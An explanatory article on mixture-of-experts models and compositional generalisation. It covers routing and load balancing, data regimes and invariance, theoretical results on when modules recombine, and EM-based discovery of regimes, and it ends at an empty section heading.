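# Mixture-of-experts and compositional generalisation: separate experts for separate regimes, and how they hold up under new conditions

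## What are experts, regimes and compositional generalisation?

A mixture-of-experts model is a machine-learning model that divides its work among several sub-models, called experts. Each expert has its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A router, or gate, selects which experts process each input and sets how much weight each expert's output gets. A monolithic model uses all its parameters for every input.

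Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Someone who knows cows and beaches recognises a cow on a beach, but an image classifier may fail to do so if the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. This example comes from *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), an overview of causal methods for machine learning. Most theory about learning from data assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A test that fits this assumption is in-distribution, and any other test is out-of-distribution (OOD). The term OOD is not very informative unless one also specifies how the data differ.

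The hope in using mixture-of-experts for compositional generalisation is that new conditions might require only a new selection from the same experts. This could work if the process behind the data consists of a few stable rules and each expert has learned one of them.

### The mixture formula and the router

For M experts, the output on an input x is

f(x) = Σ g_m(x) f_m(x), summed over m = 1, …, M,

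where f_m(x) is the output of expert m and g_m(x) is the router's weight for that expert on that input. The router is usually small. In its simplest form it multiplies x by a trainable matrix, which yields one score h_m(x) per expert, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

g_m(x) = exp(h_m(x)) / Σ_j exp(h_j(x)).

The weights are then positive and add up to 1. Three experts with scores 2, 1 and 0 get the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their outputs are 10, 20 and 40, the model's output is about 15.1.

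This is soft routing, in which every expert runs on every input. Ordinary gradient descent, which changes parameters in small steps that reduce the error, can train the whole system because small changes in the scores produce small changes in the output. The drawback is that each input requires computation for all M experts. In *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of networks built from separable parts, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023) also object that each training example alters all the experts, so they are less separate than they look.

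Top-k routing runs only the k experts with the highest scores. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, add random noise to the scores, keep the k largest and set the rest to minus infinity. The softmax then gives the other experts a weight of exactly zero, so the computer can skip them. With k = 2 and no noise, the example above gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of 12.7. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (Mu and Lin, 2025) explains that other designs apply the softmax before selecting the experts. The selected weights, 0.67 and 0.24 in this example, then add up to less than 1 unless the model rescales them.

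The order of selection and softmax matters when k = 1, the setting Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) use in *Switch Transformers*. Selecting the expert before applying the softmax would give it a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the router would receive no training signal. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer therefore take the softmax over all experts and multiply the selected expert's output by its weight, so that the score still affects the result.

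Routing need not be learned. When someone knows beforehand which parts of a model should process an input, a fixed rule can select them. In an example from Ruder and colleagues, the rule selects the Swahili module and the dialogue module for a dialogue in Swahili.

Learned routers have a characteristic weakness. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tends to settle on the same few experts, and that the imbalance feeds itself: the favoured experts get more training, become better, and so attract still more inputs. The end state is collapse, in which some experts go almost unused and others do the work of several. Load balancing is the standard countermeasure. Fedus and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective,

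α · M · Σ s_m P_m,

where s_m is the share of inputs that go to expert m, P_m is the average weight that the router gives it, and α is a small constant. Four equally used experts incur a penalty of α. If one of the four takes everything with full weight, the penalty is 4α. Fedus and colleagues also cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per expert at the average load times a factor such as 1.25, and tokens above the cap skip the layer.

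Balance concerns only how much of the input each expert handles. Four experts that each take a random quarter of the inputs satisfy the penalty perfectly, even though all four have learned the same thing. Ruder and colleagues suspect that balancing can even work against a clean division, since it may force several experts to learn the same concept.

### From competing experts to sparse layers

Robert Jacobs and Geoffrey Hinton presented the idea at a summer school in Pittsburgh in 1988, and it became known through *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). The paper addressed interference, which occurs when a single network learns several subtasks and the changes that help with one damage the others, so that learning is slow and generalises badly. Separate experts would confine each change to the expert concerned. The new system learned how to divide the task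 into subtasks, whereas an earlier system by Hampshire and Waibel needed someone to supply the division.

Much of the paper concerns the choice of error function. If y is the correct answer, the obvious choice is the squared error of the blended output, (y − Σ g_m f_m)². Suppose y is 10 and two equally weighted experts give 0 and 20. The blended error is zero, yet neither expert is useful alone, because each has learned only to cancel the other's mistake. Jacobs and colleagues proposed averaging the errors instead of the outputs, which gives Σ g_m (y − f_m)². The same pair now has an error of 100, and to reduce it each expert must produce the whole answer by itself, which matters if it is to be reused with different experts. Their simulations used a logarithmic variant, which adapts the best-fitting expert fastest.

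Their test case was four vowels, spoken by 75 people, that form two easily confused pairs. Each expert could separate classes only with a straight line. Different experts specialised in different pairs, and in every run with four or eight experts, only two or three kept a weight noticeably above zero. *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1991) nested the scheme, with networks competing to split the input space into regions within regions.

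In this early work, the mixture was the whole model. According to Shazeer and colleagues, Eigen and colleagues placed several mixtures, each with its own router, inside one deep network in 2013. Shazeer and colleagues then made such a layer sparse, with up to thousands of experts, only a few of which run for each word. In the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the experts usually replace the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

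The motive for using experts had changed along the way. Fedus and colleagues say they want as many parameters as possible for a constant amount of computation per token. In Mixtral 8×7B, an example that Mu and Lin give, each token uses 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters. Robustness to new conditions is not part of this goal. Ruder and colleagues call the aims of this line of work orthogonal to those of researchers who want modules to recombine. So the commercial success of sparse language models is not, by itself, evidence that their experts correspond to anything in the world.

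### Regimes, domains and independent mechanisms

A regime is a part of the data-generating process within which the relation between input and output stays the same. For example, if walking takes 12 minutes per kilometre and cycling takes 4, the data for a model that predicts journey times has two regimes, walking and cycling, each with its own rule for calculating time from distance.

A domain is a labelled source of data, here the journeys recorded in one city. In image research the domains might be photographs and sketches. One city contains both walkers and cyclists, and two cities can share the cycling rule to the minute, so the city's name on a record does not reveal which rule produced it. In symbols, the data of domain d follow

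p_d(x, y) = Σ_r p_d(r) · p_d(x | r) · p(y | x, r):

the share of each regime r, times the distribution of inputs within that regime, times its rule. The rule carries no subscript d, because it is the part that stays put. Researchers call this property invariance. Specialisation, in turn, is the degree to which each expert serves one regime and each regime has one expert.

The usual reason to expect stable rules is the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives a standard statement of it, which is that the process generating the data consists of autonomous modules that neither influence nor inform one another. Changing one module leaves the others as they were, just as a new railway timetable does not slow cyclists down. Knowing one module also gives no clue to another, so nobody can work out the timetable from the speed of bicycles.

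The same paper illustrates the principle with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint data differ, but the effect of altitude on temperature is physical and should be nearly identical in both. A model fitted in the reverse direction, from temperature to altitude, would differ between the countries. The mechanisms are independent even though altitude and temperature are correlated, because where the stations are placed has nothing to do with how air cools. Under a companion hypothesis, sparse mechanism shift, small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. The principle and the hypothesis are both assumptions about the world, and neither implies that a trained network will contain parts that match the mechanisms.

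The causal and mixture literatures use the word "mechanism" slightly differently. In a causal model, all the mechanisms act together on every data point, whereas the regimes in a mixture are often alternatives, with one applying to each example. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2018) connects the two uses. Each image in the paper has gone through one of several transformations, such as a shift or a contrast inversion, but is not labelled with the transformation applied. Experts learn to undo the transformations by competing for the images.

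### Four kinds of change

"New conditions" can mean at least four things for the journey model.

| Kind of change | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New proportions | Only the shares of the known regimes | A city where nine journeys in ten are by bicycle, after training on an even split |
| New inputs | The inputs that a known regime receives; its rule holds | Bicycle rides of 40 km, after training on rides under 10 km |
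| New combination | The joint appearance of known regimes in one example | A journey partly on foot and partly by bicycle, after training on journeys of a single kind |
| Unseen regime | A rule that no training example followed | The first ferry passengers |

Some of these changes have standard names. New proportions correspond to sub-population shift in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), where the components p_i(x, y) of the mixture Σ α_i p_i(x, y) stay the same but their weights change from α_i to β_i. New inputs are a covariate shift inside one regime. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation from input to output alone, and concept shift as the reverse. Prior probability shift is a change in the proportions of answers rather than regimes, so it has no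 exact counterpart in the table.

The terms can mislead when the regime is hidden. Suppose a 2 km journey takes 24 minutes on foot and 8 by bicycle. The average is 16 minutes if half the travellers cycle and 9.6 if nine in ten do. An analyst who sees only distances and times will conclude that the relation between them has shifted, although the rule for each mode of travel has not changed. A mixture of experts can do better only if its inputs contain some information about the mode of travel, because otherwise the router cannot tell which expert to use.

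For a new combination, the symbol r in the formula must stand for a set or sequence of regimes instead of a single one. Whether a case counts as a new combination or an unseen regime then depends on the list of parts. For example, if the traveller who walks and cycles also spends three minutes unlocking the bicycle, one list may treat the trip as a new combination, while another may treat the unlocking as a small regime that was absent from training. Researchers should therefore state which list they use. Real changes also occur together, as when a new city has more cyclists, longer rides and a ferry.

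### Three ways of combining experts

The simplest way is to choose one expert and use its output alone. For a journey entirely by bicycle, the cycling expert is enough.

The mixture formula multiplies each expert's output by a weight and adds the results. If a traveller walks 30% of the distance at 12 minutes per kilometre and cycles the other 70% at 4, the average pace is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 4 = 6.4 minutes per kilometre. The formula works in this case because the average pace is a weighted average of the two paces. It would be wrong for an energy bill with one expert for heating and one for cooking, because the bill is the total of the two, and a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 can never exceed the larger item. Weights can also represent uncertainty. If the router assigns weights because it is uncertain whether somebody walked or cycled the whole way, the formula gives a pace between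 the two that matches neither.

Experts can also work in sequence, f_2(f_1(x)). For a commuter who cycles to the station and takes a train, the cycling expert converts departure time into arrival time at the platform, and the railway expert converts that into arrival time in town. The order matters, and the first expert's output must be something the second can use. Ruder and colleagues describe the same arrangement in language processing, where a module for a language feeds a module for a task. Guaraní has no annotated data for training a grammatical parser, but a user can train the parsing module on another language and then replace that language's module with one for Guaraní. Sparse language models combine experts in both ways, taking weighted sums within each layer and applying the layers in sequence.

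A prediction can therefore be wrong because the expert learned a poor rule, the router picked the wrong expert, or the experts' outputs were sound but did not combine correctly. Experimenters can rule out routing errors with oracle routing, which uses the true regime label to select the expert. Any remaining error comes from the experts or from the way their outputs combine.

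## Why could separate experts survive a change of conditions, and what must hold for that?

The case for separate experts rests on a way of splitting up the relation between input and output:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r).

Each expert represents the rule for one regime, p(y | x, r), and the router represents p(r | x), the probability that regime r applies to the input x. If conditions change but the rules don't, only the router can become outdated.

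### A change of proportions

Suppose that x has mean 0 and variance 1. In regime A the output is y = 2x, in regime B it is y = −x, and 90% of the training examples follow A. A single straight line y = wx has the expected squared error

0.9 · (2 − w)² + 0.1 · (−1 − w)².

The line's error is smallest at w = 1.7, where it equals 0.81. If the proportions flip so that only 10% of examples follow A, the same line's error rises to 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.57, even though neither rule has changed. Two experts with slopes 2 and −1 have an error of 0 before and after the flip, provided the router always picks the right one.

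The error of 6.57 has two parts. A line refitted to the new proportions would have a slope of −0.7 and again an error of 0.81, because no single line can follow both rules. The other 5.76 comes from using a line fitted to the old proportions, and equals the squared difference between the slopes 1.7 and −0.7. Correct experts avoid the 5.76 because their slopes don't depend on how common each regime is. They avoid the 0.81 only if the input contains something besides x that indicates the regime.

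Without a cue, the router can do no better than give expert A a weight of 0.9 on every input. The blended output is 0.9 × 2x + 0.1 × (−x) = 1.7x, which is the single line again, with the same errors. Separate experts still help somewhat, because once somebody has estimated the new share of A and set the weight to 0.1, the old experts give the best available line without retraining.

Many real cues only partly identify the regime. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B for an input are the ratio of the two regimes' shares times the ratio of the input's probabilities under them. When the shares flip from 9:1 to 1:9, the odds fall by a factor of 81 for every input. A router that was exactly right in training therefore stays exactly right only for inputs whose cue identifies the regime with certainty.

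The figure of 0 also assumes perfect experts and stable rules. In practice, routing errors and limited data raise it. If regime A's rule changed to y = 2.5x, expert A would have a squared error of 0.25 on its own examples, though expert B would be as accurate as before. New inputs can also cause errors, even when the rule is stable. If expert A was trained only on values of x between −1 and 1, its output at x = 5 depends on how it extrapolates.

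### A monolithic model with the same cue

The comparison so far is unfair to the single model, because only the router had access to the cue. Suppose the router and the single model both receive the cue as a variable c, which is 1 in regime A and −1 in regime B. The formula y = (0.5 + 1.5c) · x is then correct in both regimes, so any single model that can multiply c by x can represent the same function as the two experts.

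An ordinary neural network can do it without multiplication. A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise. If x never goes beyond ±K, three such units are enough:

y = 2 · ReLU(x + Kc) − ReLU(x − Kc) − 1.5K · ReLU(c + 1) + K.

In regime A, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is 2x. In regime B, the first and third units output zero and the sum is −x. The network therefore behaves exactly as if it had a router and separate experts, although it was built with neither.

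Any advantage of separate experts must therefore come from which function training finds. Many functions fit a finite training set, and the architecture influences which one the model learns. Dividing a model into experts may favour functions that split along the regimes, but training the experts and router together can also produce the wrong split.

### Why a perfect fit leaves new combinations open

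After the flip, each test example still followed one rule that training had covered. New combinations are harder. Take two features a and b, each 0 or 1, and suppose that training includes every case except a = b = 1:

y = 1 + 2a + 3b + θab.

The three training cases have outputs 1, 3 and 4, and every value of θ fits them perfectly. A model that adds the outputs of one expert for a and another for b has θ = 0 built in, so it predicts 6 for the missing case. That is correct if a and b do not interact. If they interact with θ = −5, the correct output is 1, and the model's prediction is off by 5 even though it fits all the training cases. Separate experts fill the gap in the data by assuming no interaction, so they help only to the extent that this assumption is true.

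In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) define this gap in general terms. The combinatorial space contains every combination of the individual values seen in training, and the combinatorial gap is the set of those combinations that training never covered. Models that give the same outputs on all the training data may give different outputs in the gap, so we cannot tell from training accuracy which of them will compose correctly.

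Nam and colleagues' benchmark tests world models, which predict how an environment responds to an action. In one training task, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target, so most recordings that start far from the block show the agent moving towards it. The test task, Avoid-T, uses familiar positions and movements, but the agent has to stay away from the block. A model trained on Push-T performs poorly there. Nam and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut. When the position nearly determines the action in the recordings, a model can predict what happens next from the position alone and ignore the action. Predictions also got worse for models given the true state of the environment instead of images, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. The benchmark compares several families of world model but doesn't test modular against monolithic designs, so it provides no evidence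 that separate experts would solve the problem.

### Separating shared structure from individual detail

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Their networks are linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, but a hidden layer changes how training proceeds. Each dataset contains every combination of n two-valued features, coded as 1 and −1. With three features, such as size (large or small), shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue), a dataset has eight examples.

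The input for each example has a compositional part, which lists its features, and a non-compositional part, which identifies the example as a whole. The non-compositional part consists of indicators that equal r for that example and 0 for all others. The output has the same two parts. To illustrate the mathematics, an agent has to find an object from its features and position. It must produce a series of turns that depend on the features and one memorised routine specific to that object.

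A network can compute the turns from the features, the indicators or both, and all three options fit the training data equally well. Only the features help with a new object, because its indicator was never on during training.

Jarvis and colleagues therefore define systematicity as finding and learning a sub-structure with a lower rank than the whole dataset. Rank is the number of linearly independent directions in the data. The three features have rank 3, and the indicators raise the rank of the full dataset to 8, so a network needs all eight examples to learn the full mapping. A module that deals only with the features can learn its part from three examples if no two are opposites. For instance, a large red square and a small blue circle are opposites, and a linear map that is right for one must also be right for the other, so the second example adds no information.

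Of the 56 ways to pick three examples from eight, 32 contain no opposites, which gives the 57% chance that Jarvis and colleagues report. With four examples, 64 of the 70 selections are sufficient, or 91%. A module restricted to the features would therefore very probably handle all eight objects after training on half of them. The benefit grows with the number of features, since each new feature doubles the number of objects but adds only one to the rank.

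Their main result is that a dense network, in which all inputs and outputs share the same hidden layer, never learns a purely systematic mapping on any dataset in this family. Gradient descent breaks the task into separate patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs, and with a hidden layer it learns the strong ones first. The pattern that produces the turns includes both the features and the indicators, because the two correlate across the training set, so the network learns them together.

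Giving each part of the output its own hidden layer helps only partly, because the module for the turns still receives the indicators as input. The mapping becomes fully systematic when one module connects only features to turns and another connects only indicators to routines. If even a few indicators remain among the feature module's inputs, its output no longer depends on the features alone.

Purity is a strict standard, however, and a small calculation shows how much the impurity can matter. Suppose that a dense linear network starts from near-zero weights and trains on N examples whose features are uncorrelated, with k copies of the indicators of strength r. The share of each feature output that it takes from the feature itself is

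N / (N + k · r²).

With four training examples and a single set of indicators of strength 1, the share is 0.8. On the four unseen objects, the network outputs 0.8 where it should output 1, so the sign of every feature is still correct. With four examples and indicators four times as strong, the share falls to 0.2. With a thousand examples and indicators of strength 1, it rises to 0.999. A dense network therefore never reaches a fully systematic mapping, but it can come very close when there are many examples and the identifying details are weak.

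Jarvis and colleagues tested their conclusions on images of three handwritten digits placed side by side. The networks had 30 outputs for identifying each digit separately and 1,000 for identifying the whole number. They compared a single convolutional network, a standard design for images, with a split network that had two parallel sets of layers, each half the size, one for each set of outputs. Only the digit outputs of the split network generalised well, with a test error near zero over ten runs. The researchers chose the split themselves, so the experiment shows that a correct split helps, but not how a learner would find it.

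They also describe how a natural dataset could spoil an expert. If many images of red things contain a Ferrari logo, a module intended to detect red may partly learn to detect the logo. Oracle routing would not help with a red ball, because the fault is inside the expert.

### When do the data determine the modules?

In the work of Jarvis and colleagues the modules are fixed parts of a network. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, asked when a learner can recover hidden modules from tasks that mix them. They used a teacher network to generate the tasks. The teacher has M modules, each a table of weights Θ_m, and a task combines a few of them by adding their weights:

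W(z) = Σ_m z_m Θ_m, output = aᵀ ψ(W(z) x).

The vector z contains the amount of each module in the task, with zeros for absent modules. The function ψ is the nonlinearity of the hidden units, and a contains the output weights, which all tasks share. The student has the same form, called a hypernetwork because one part of it generates the weights of another. It receives inputs and outputs but not z, which it must infer for each task.

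Schug and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also solve every other combination of the modules. Every module must occur in at least one training task (compositional support). The tasks must also share modules, so that no group of modules always appears apart from the rest (connected support). Finally, the student must match the teacher in size, because a student with a spare module for every task could memorise each task separately.

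In one example of a broken link, the training tasks mix modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6, but no task mixes any of the first three modules with any of the last three. The student has met all six modules but may still fail on a mixture of 1 and 6. Adding tasks that mix 3 and 4 solves the problem.

The failure arises because a network's hidden units have no fixed order. For example, a network might have one input x and two ReLU hidden units, whose outputs it adds. Module P gives these units the weights 3 and −1, and module Q gives them −1 and 3. At x = 1, each module alone outputs 3. A task that combines the modules adds their weights, giving 2 and 2, and the output is 4. If a student has stored Q in the reverse order, as 3 and −1, its output is still correct for each module alone at every x. But when it combines them, it gets the weights 6 and −2, and at x = 1 it outputs 6 instead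 of 4. Only a training task that involves both modules would reveal the mistake.

When experts each learn one regime separately and the model combines them by adding parameters, nothing in their training guarantees that the parameters line up. In the experiments of Schug and colleagues, the students did poorly when each training task contained a single module, even though every module had appeared in training. Adding the experts' outputs, as the usual mixture formula does, avoids the problem of order because rearranging an expert's units doesn't change its output. In this example, however, adding outputs gives 3 + 3 = 6, but the correct answer is 4. The learner needs to combine experts in a way that matches the process that generated the data.

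When the conditions hold, few tasks are enough. For tasks that mix two modules, the theorem requires three tasks per linked pair, so the repaired example, which has five linked pairs, needs 15. A chain of M modules needs 3(M − 1) tasks, while the number of possible subsets of modules grows exponentially with M.

The theorem does not require a one-to-one match between learned and true modules. A student whose two modules are Θ_1 + Θ_2 and Θ_1 − Θ_2 can still produce every mixture of Θ_1 and Θ_2 with suitable coefficients. Each learned module therefore need not correspond to a single true module when the model can blend them. If a router selects only one expert, however, each expert needs to contain a complete rule.

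Schug and colleagues compared hypernetworks with two monolithic methods, using limited data. ANIL learns shared features and adapts only the final layer to each task, while MAML adapts the whole network from a shared starting point. On unseen combinations of modules, the hypernetworks achieved high accuracy and both monolithic methods failed. When one module was missing from training altogether, the hypernetworks did worse than the monolithic methods, as expected if they relied on the modules. Hypernetworks also did better in two simulated grid worlds. In one, an agent's preferences for coloured objects were sums of up to three of eight parts. In the other, goals combined a maze, an object, an action and a quadrant.

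In the experiments, some extra size helped the students to train, but students with more than eight times the teacher's hidden units and twice its modules recovered the modules less well when tasks used all-or-nothing combinations. Accuracy fell on tasks that mixed more modules than any training task had, even when the student had identified the modules. The data required seemed to grow unfavourably with the number of modules. The theorem applies to a student that already fits perfectly and does not guarantee that gradient descent will produce one.

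### Mechanisms that depend on few inputs

Dividing a task into modules can save more data when each module has fewer inputs. Suppose a task has six inputs and a learner needs to see ten values of each to learn their effect. If the learner can't assume any structure, it must see all 10⁶ combinations. If the output is the sum of three modules with two inputs each, it can vary one pair at a time, and 3 × 100 = 300 combinations are enough. For twelve inputs and six modules, the figures are 10¹² and 600. The contrast is even sharper in theoretical work on neural networks that learn modular tasks, where the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the task for non-modular networks but does not depend on it for modular ones.

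All of this assumes that each module receives the right inputs. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), the researchers built the correct separation of inputs into one of their networks. The networks learned functions of the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)], in which each input goes through its own function before the results are added. One network was fully connected, one had a narrow middle layer, and one first processed x₁ and x₂ in separate channels. All three can represent such functions in principle, and the separate channels allowed generalisation far outside the training distribution. When the target was a Gaussian surface, the outputs of the two channels were quadratic curves, which are the true components because a Gaussian is an exponential function of a sum of squares.

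A theorem in *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters that each module has few inputs, even when modules interact in complicated ways. The paper describes an image as the result of a hierarchy of concepts, where a separate mechanism produces each concept from the parent concepts above it. A model can generalise to a new combination if, for every mechanism, the values its parents will take have already occurred together in some training example. This example can differ between mechanisms.

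Their illustration is a peacock eating rice. A model that has never seen this can learn how a beak picks up rice from pictures of chickens, and learn the tail from pictures of peacocks doing something else. This works only because the pecking mechanism has the beak and the rice as its parents and does not depend on the tail. If peacocks had to hold their heads differently to balance their tails while eating, the tail would become a parent too, and pictures of chickens would no longer be enough to learn how a peacock pecks.

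Mechanisms with fewer parents are easier to cover. Two parents with two values each have four joint values, and ten such parents have 1,024. The theorem sets no maximum number of parents, but the fewer each mechanism has, the more new combinations a given training set supports.

### Identifying modules and recombining them

Covering every mechanism helps a learner little if it has not separated the mechanisms from one another. Kong, Xie and colleagues therefore also ask whether pairs of texts and images are enough to recover the concepts. One of their conditions is that the image preserves enough information to work back to the concepts. They aim to match each learned variable to exactly one true concept, which is a stricter kind of recovery than Schug and colleagues aim for.

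Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, make the same separation for language models that solve problems in written steps. They distinguish skills, which are local operations such as substituting an expression into an equation, from routing mechanisms, which determine which earlier result goes into the next step. These routing mechanisms are different from a router that selects experts. Identification means recovering the skills and routing mechanisms as separate units. Recombination then succeeds on a new problem if every local connection the problem requires has occurred somewhere in training.

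Identification is difficult when the demonstrations are too uniform. If every worked solution substitutes immediately after isolating a variable, a model can learn the two steps as a single block and still reproduce every demonstration perfectly. Kong, Liu and colleagues express the problem as the distance between the distribution over all valid solutions and the distribution over only those the demonstrations reveal. The demonstrations alone are consistent with both. If they reveal an average share s of the valid solutions, weighted by probability, the distance is 2(1 − s), or 0.8 when s = 0.6.

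Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and learns from those that earn a reward, can reveal some of the missing solutions. Suppose a model makes a certain choice in 10 of every 100 attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Of the 24 successful attempts, 6 include the choice, so training on the successes raises its share from 10% towards 25%. This works only if the model makes the choice at least occasionally and the choice is rewarded more often than the alternatives.

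Kong, Liu and colleagues tested the account on chains of text transformations. Reinforcement learning on compound tasks taught the individual operations as effectively as direct training did, and the models could also use the operations in new chains. When an operation was withheld during reinforcement learning, practising it in isolation did not make up for the omission, but practising chains that contained it did. This is consistent with the poor performance of Schug and colleagues' students when each task contained only one module. In both cases, the learner had to see parts working together before it could combine them in new ways. However, this evidence concerns the training data, and the modules in this theory are parts of a solution that need not correspond to separate sets of parameters.

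### Can scale take the place of separate modules?

Large monolithic networks are the obvious alternative to separate experts. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain feedforward networks in the hidden-module setting. The network receives an input and a description of the task, and must produce the output that the right combination of modules would give. Performance on unseen combinations improved as the number of training tasks and the size of the network grew, until it was nearly perfect.

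The form of the task description had little effect on how well the networks generalised. With 16 modules and up to three per task, they explained all the variance on unseen tasks when the description was a list of coefficients, a fixed linear scrambling of that list or a sentence. They explained between 95% and 98% when the description was a nonlinear scrambling of the list or a handful of examples, but the networks had to be larger. The number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

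Redhardt and colleagues proved that a monolithic network need not run out of capacity as combinations multiply. To imitate any such system of M modules to within an error of ε, it needs on the order of 1/√ε + M hidden units. Going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of possible triples from 560 to 4,960 but only doubles the term for the modules. Memorising every combination would take far more units than the compositional solution. The proof shows that such a network exists, but whether gradient descent is certain to find it remains an open question.

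The results of Redhardt and colleagues are compatible with those of Jarvis and colleagues, who found that dense networks never become fully systematic. The datasets of Jarvis and colleagues contain an indicator for every example, which gives the network an alternative to the compositional rule. The task descriptions in the scaling experiments contain the parts of the task but no label for the whole. In the linear case, the influence of the indicators also shrinks as the number of examples grows. Whether a dense network learns the compositional rule therefore depends on how much data it has and how easily it can learn an alternative.

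Networks that composed well also represented the parts separately. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder to identify the active modules from the hidden units, and it explained 90% to 99% of the variance on unseen tasks. In four image generators, prompts whose parts were easier to decode also produced correct pictures more often, and ease of decoding accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between types of prompt. A model without built-in experts can therefore acquire a kind of modularity in its representations.

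Scale did not remove the need for training data that covers the modules and their combinations. The networks did worse when a module was missing from training, when groups of modules never appeared together, and when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. The modules must also be connected, whatever the design, because otherwise several different teachers could have produced the same training data, and no learner could tell from the data which one is the true one. This applies to separate experts too, unless someone builds the correct assumption into them.

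Evidence from computer vision also suggests that the variety of data matters more than the amount. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis and colleagues varied the number of images, the diversity of concepts and the share of combinations covered in training. Diversity drove compositional generalisation, while more data alone did not. With wider coverage, models learned to represent a combination as the sum of its parts, a structure that can let them generalise perfectly from few combinations. The pretrained vision models DINO and CLIP performed above chance but imperfectly, so their very large training sets had given them at most part of this structure.

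The scaling results weaken the claim that composition requires separate modules, but not the claim that modules can reduce the amount of data needed. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers required fewer training tasks than plain feedforward networks, and they conclude that architecture still matters for data efficiency. This matters most when the training data covers few of the possible combinations. Nam and colleagues point out that recordings of goal-directed behaviour leave out many combinations of states and actions, which can be difficult to collect later.

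Redhardt and colleagues could control coverage because they had created the modules themselves. With real data, researchers mostly don't know the process that generated the examples, and without a list of the regimes they cannot check whether training has covered and connected them.

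## How can regimes be found in unlabelled data?

Finding regimes in unlabelled data is a circular problem, because fitting each regime's rule requires knowing which examples it produced, and working that out requires knowing the rules. Most methods start with several rough experts, assign each example to the expert that handles it best, train each expert further on its assigned examples, and repeat. They differ in how they judge which expert is best and in how much the user must specify in advance.

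### Switching regression

In switching regression, each data point lies near one of several lines, but nobody has recorded which. A common way to fit the lines is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps. The expectation step splits each point's weight among the lines, giving more to the lines that fit the point better. The maximisation step refits each line using these weights.

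Take two points each from the rules y = 2x and y = −x, and start with a slope of 1 for expert A and 0 for expert B. If both regimes are equally common and the noise has a variance of 1, a point with errors e_A and e_B gets the following weight for A:

exp(−e_A²/2) / (exp(−e_A²/2) + exp(−e_B²/2)).

| Point (x, y) | Error of A | Error of B | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
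| (2, 4) | 2 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| (1, −1) | −2 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| (2, −2) | −4 | −2 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The new slope of each line is Σ wxy / Σ wx², where w is each point's weight for that line. For A this gives 9.42 / 5 = 1.88, and for B −4.42 / 5 = −0.88. A second round gives 1.99 and −0.99, so EM has almost recovered both rules without any labels.

EM's result depends on its starting point. If both lines start with a slope of 0.5, every point counts half towards each line, and both refits give 0.5 again, so EM is stuck. Kwon, Qian and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of the EM Algorithm*, proved that EM converges from a random start when there are two lines, but it may fail with three or more. *On the Minimax Optimality of the EM Algorithm* (2020) reports that, in simulations with 32,768 points, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round when the signal is strong relative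 to the noise, and much more slowly when it is weak.

EM needs the answer y to compute the weights, so it can sort the training data into regimes. Choosing a line for a new x, whose y is unknown, still requires a router and a cue to the regime.

*MODE* (Quiblier, Friedman and Ricci, 2025) applies the same idea to laws of motion. The data are snapshots, each with a position and a velocity, in no time order, because biologists often have to destroy a cell to measure it. Each expert predicts velocity from position with a sum of a few polynomial terms. In one test, the researchers mixed two populations that obeyed the same type of equation with different settings, and told every method there were two groups. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match.

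On a predator-prey model, MODE scored 0.999, while two standard clustering methods scored 0.07 and 0.05. On the chaotic Lorenz system, MODE scored 0.96 and the others 0. The clustering methods look for shapes in the data, which fails when the groups are thoroughly mixed, whereas MODE puts together points that obey the same law. One of the clustering methods did as well as MODE on a third system, where it could still separate the groups. The predator-prey and Lorenz equations also favoured MODE because they are polynomials, the same form as its experts.

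When the regime depends on position, Quiblier and colleagues trained a neural router by gradient descent. The router tended to settle on giving the experts equal probabilities at every point, like the two lines that both start at 0.5. They added a penalty that favours a confident choice of expert for each point, and a load-balancing penalty that discourages the router from assigning every point to one expert.

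### Competition for images

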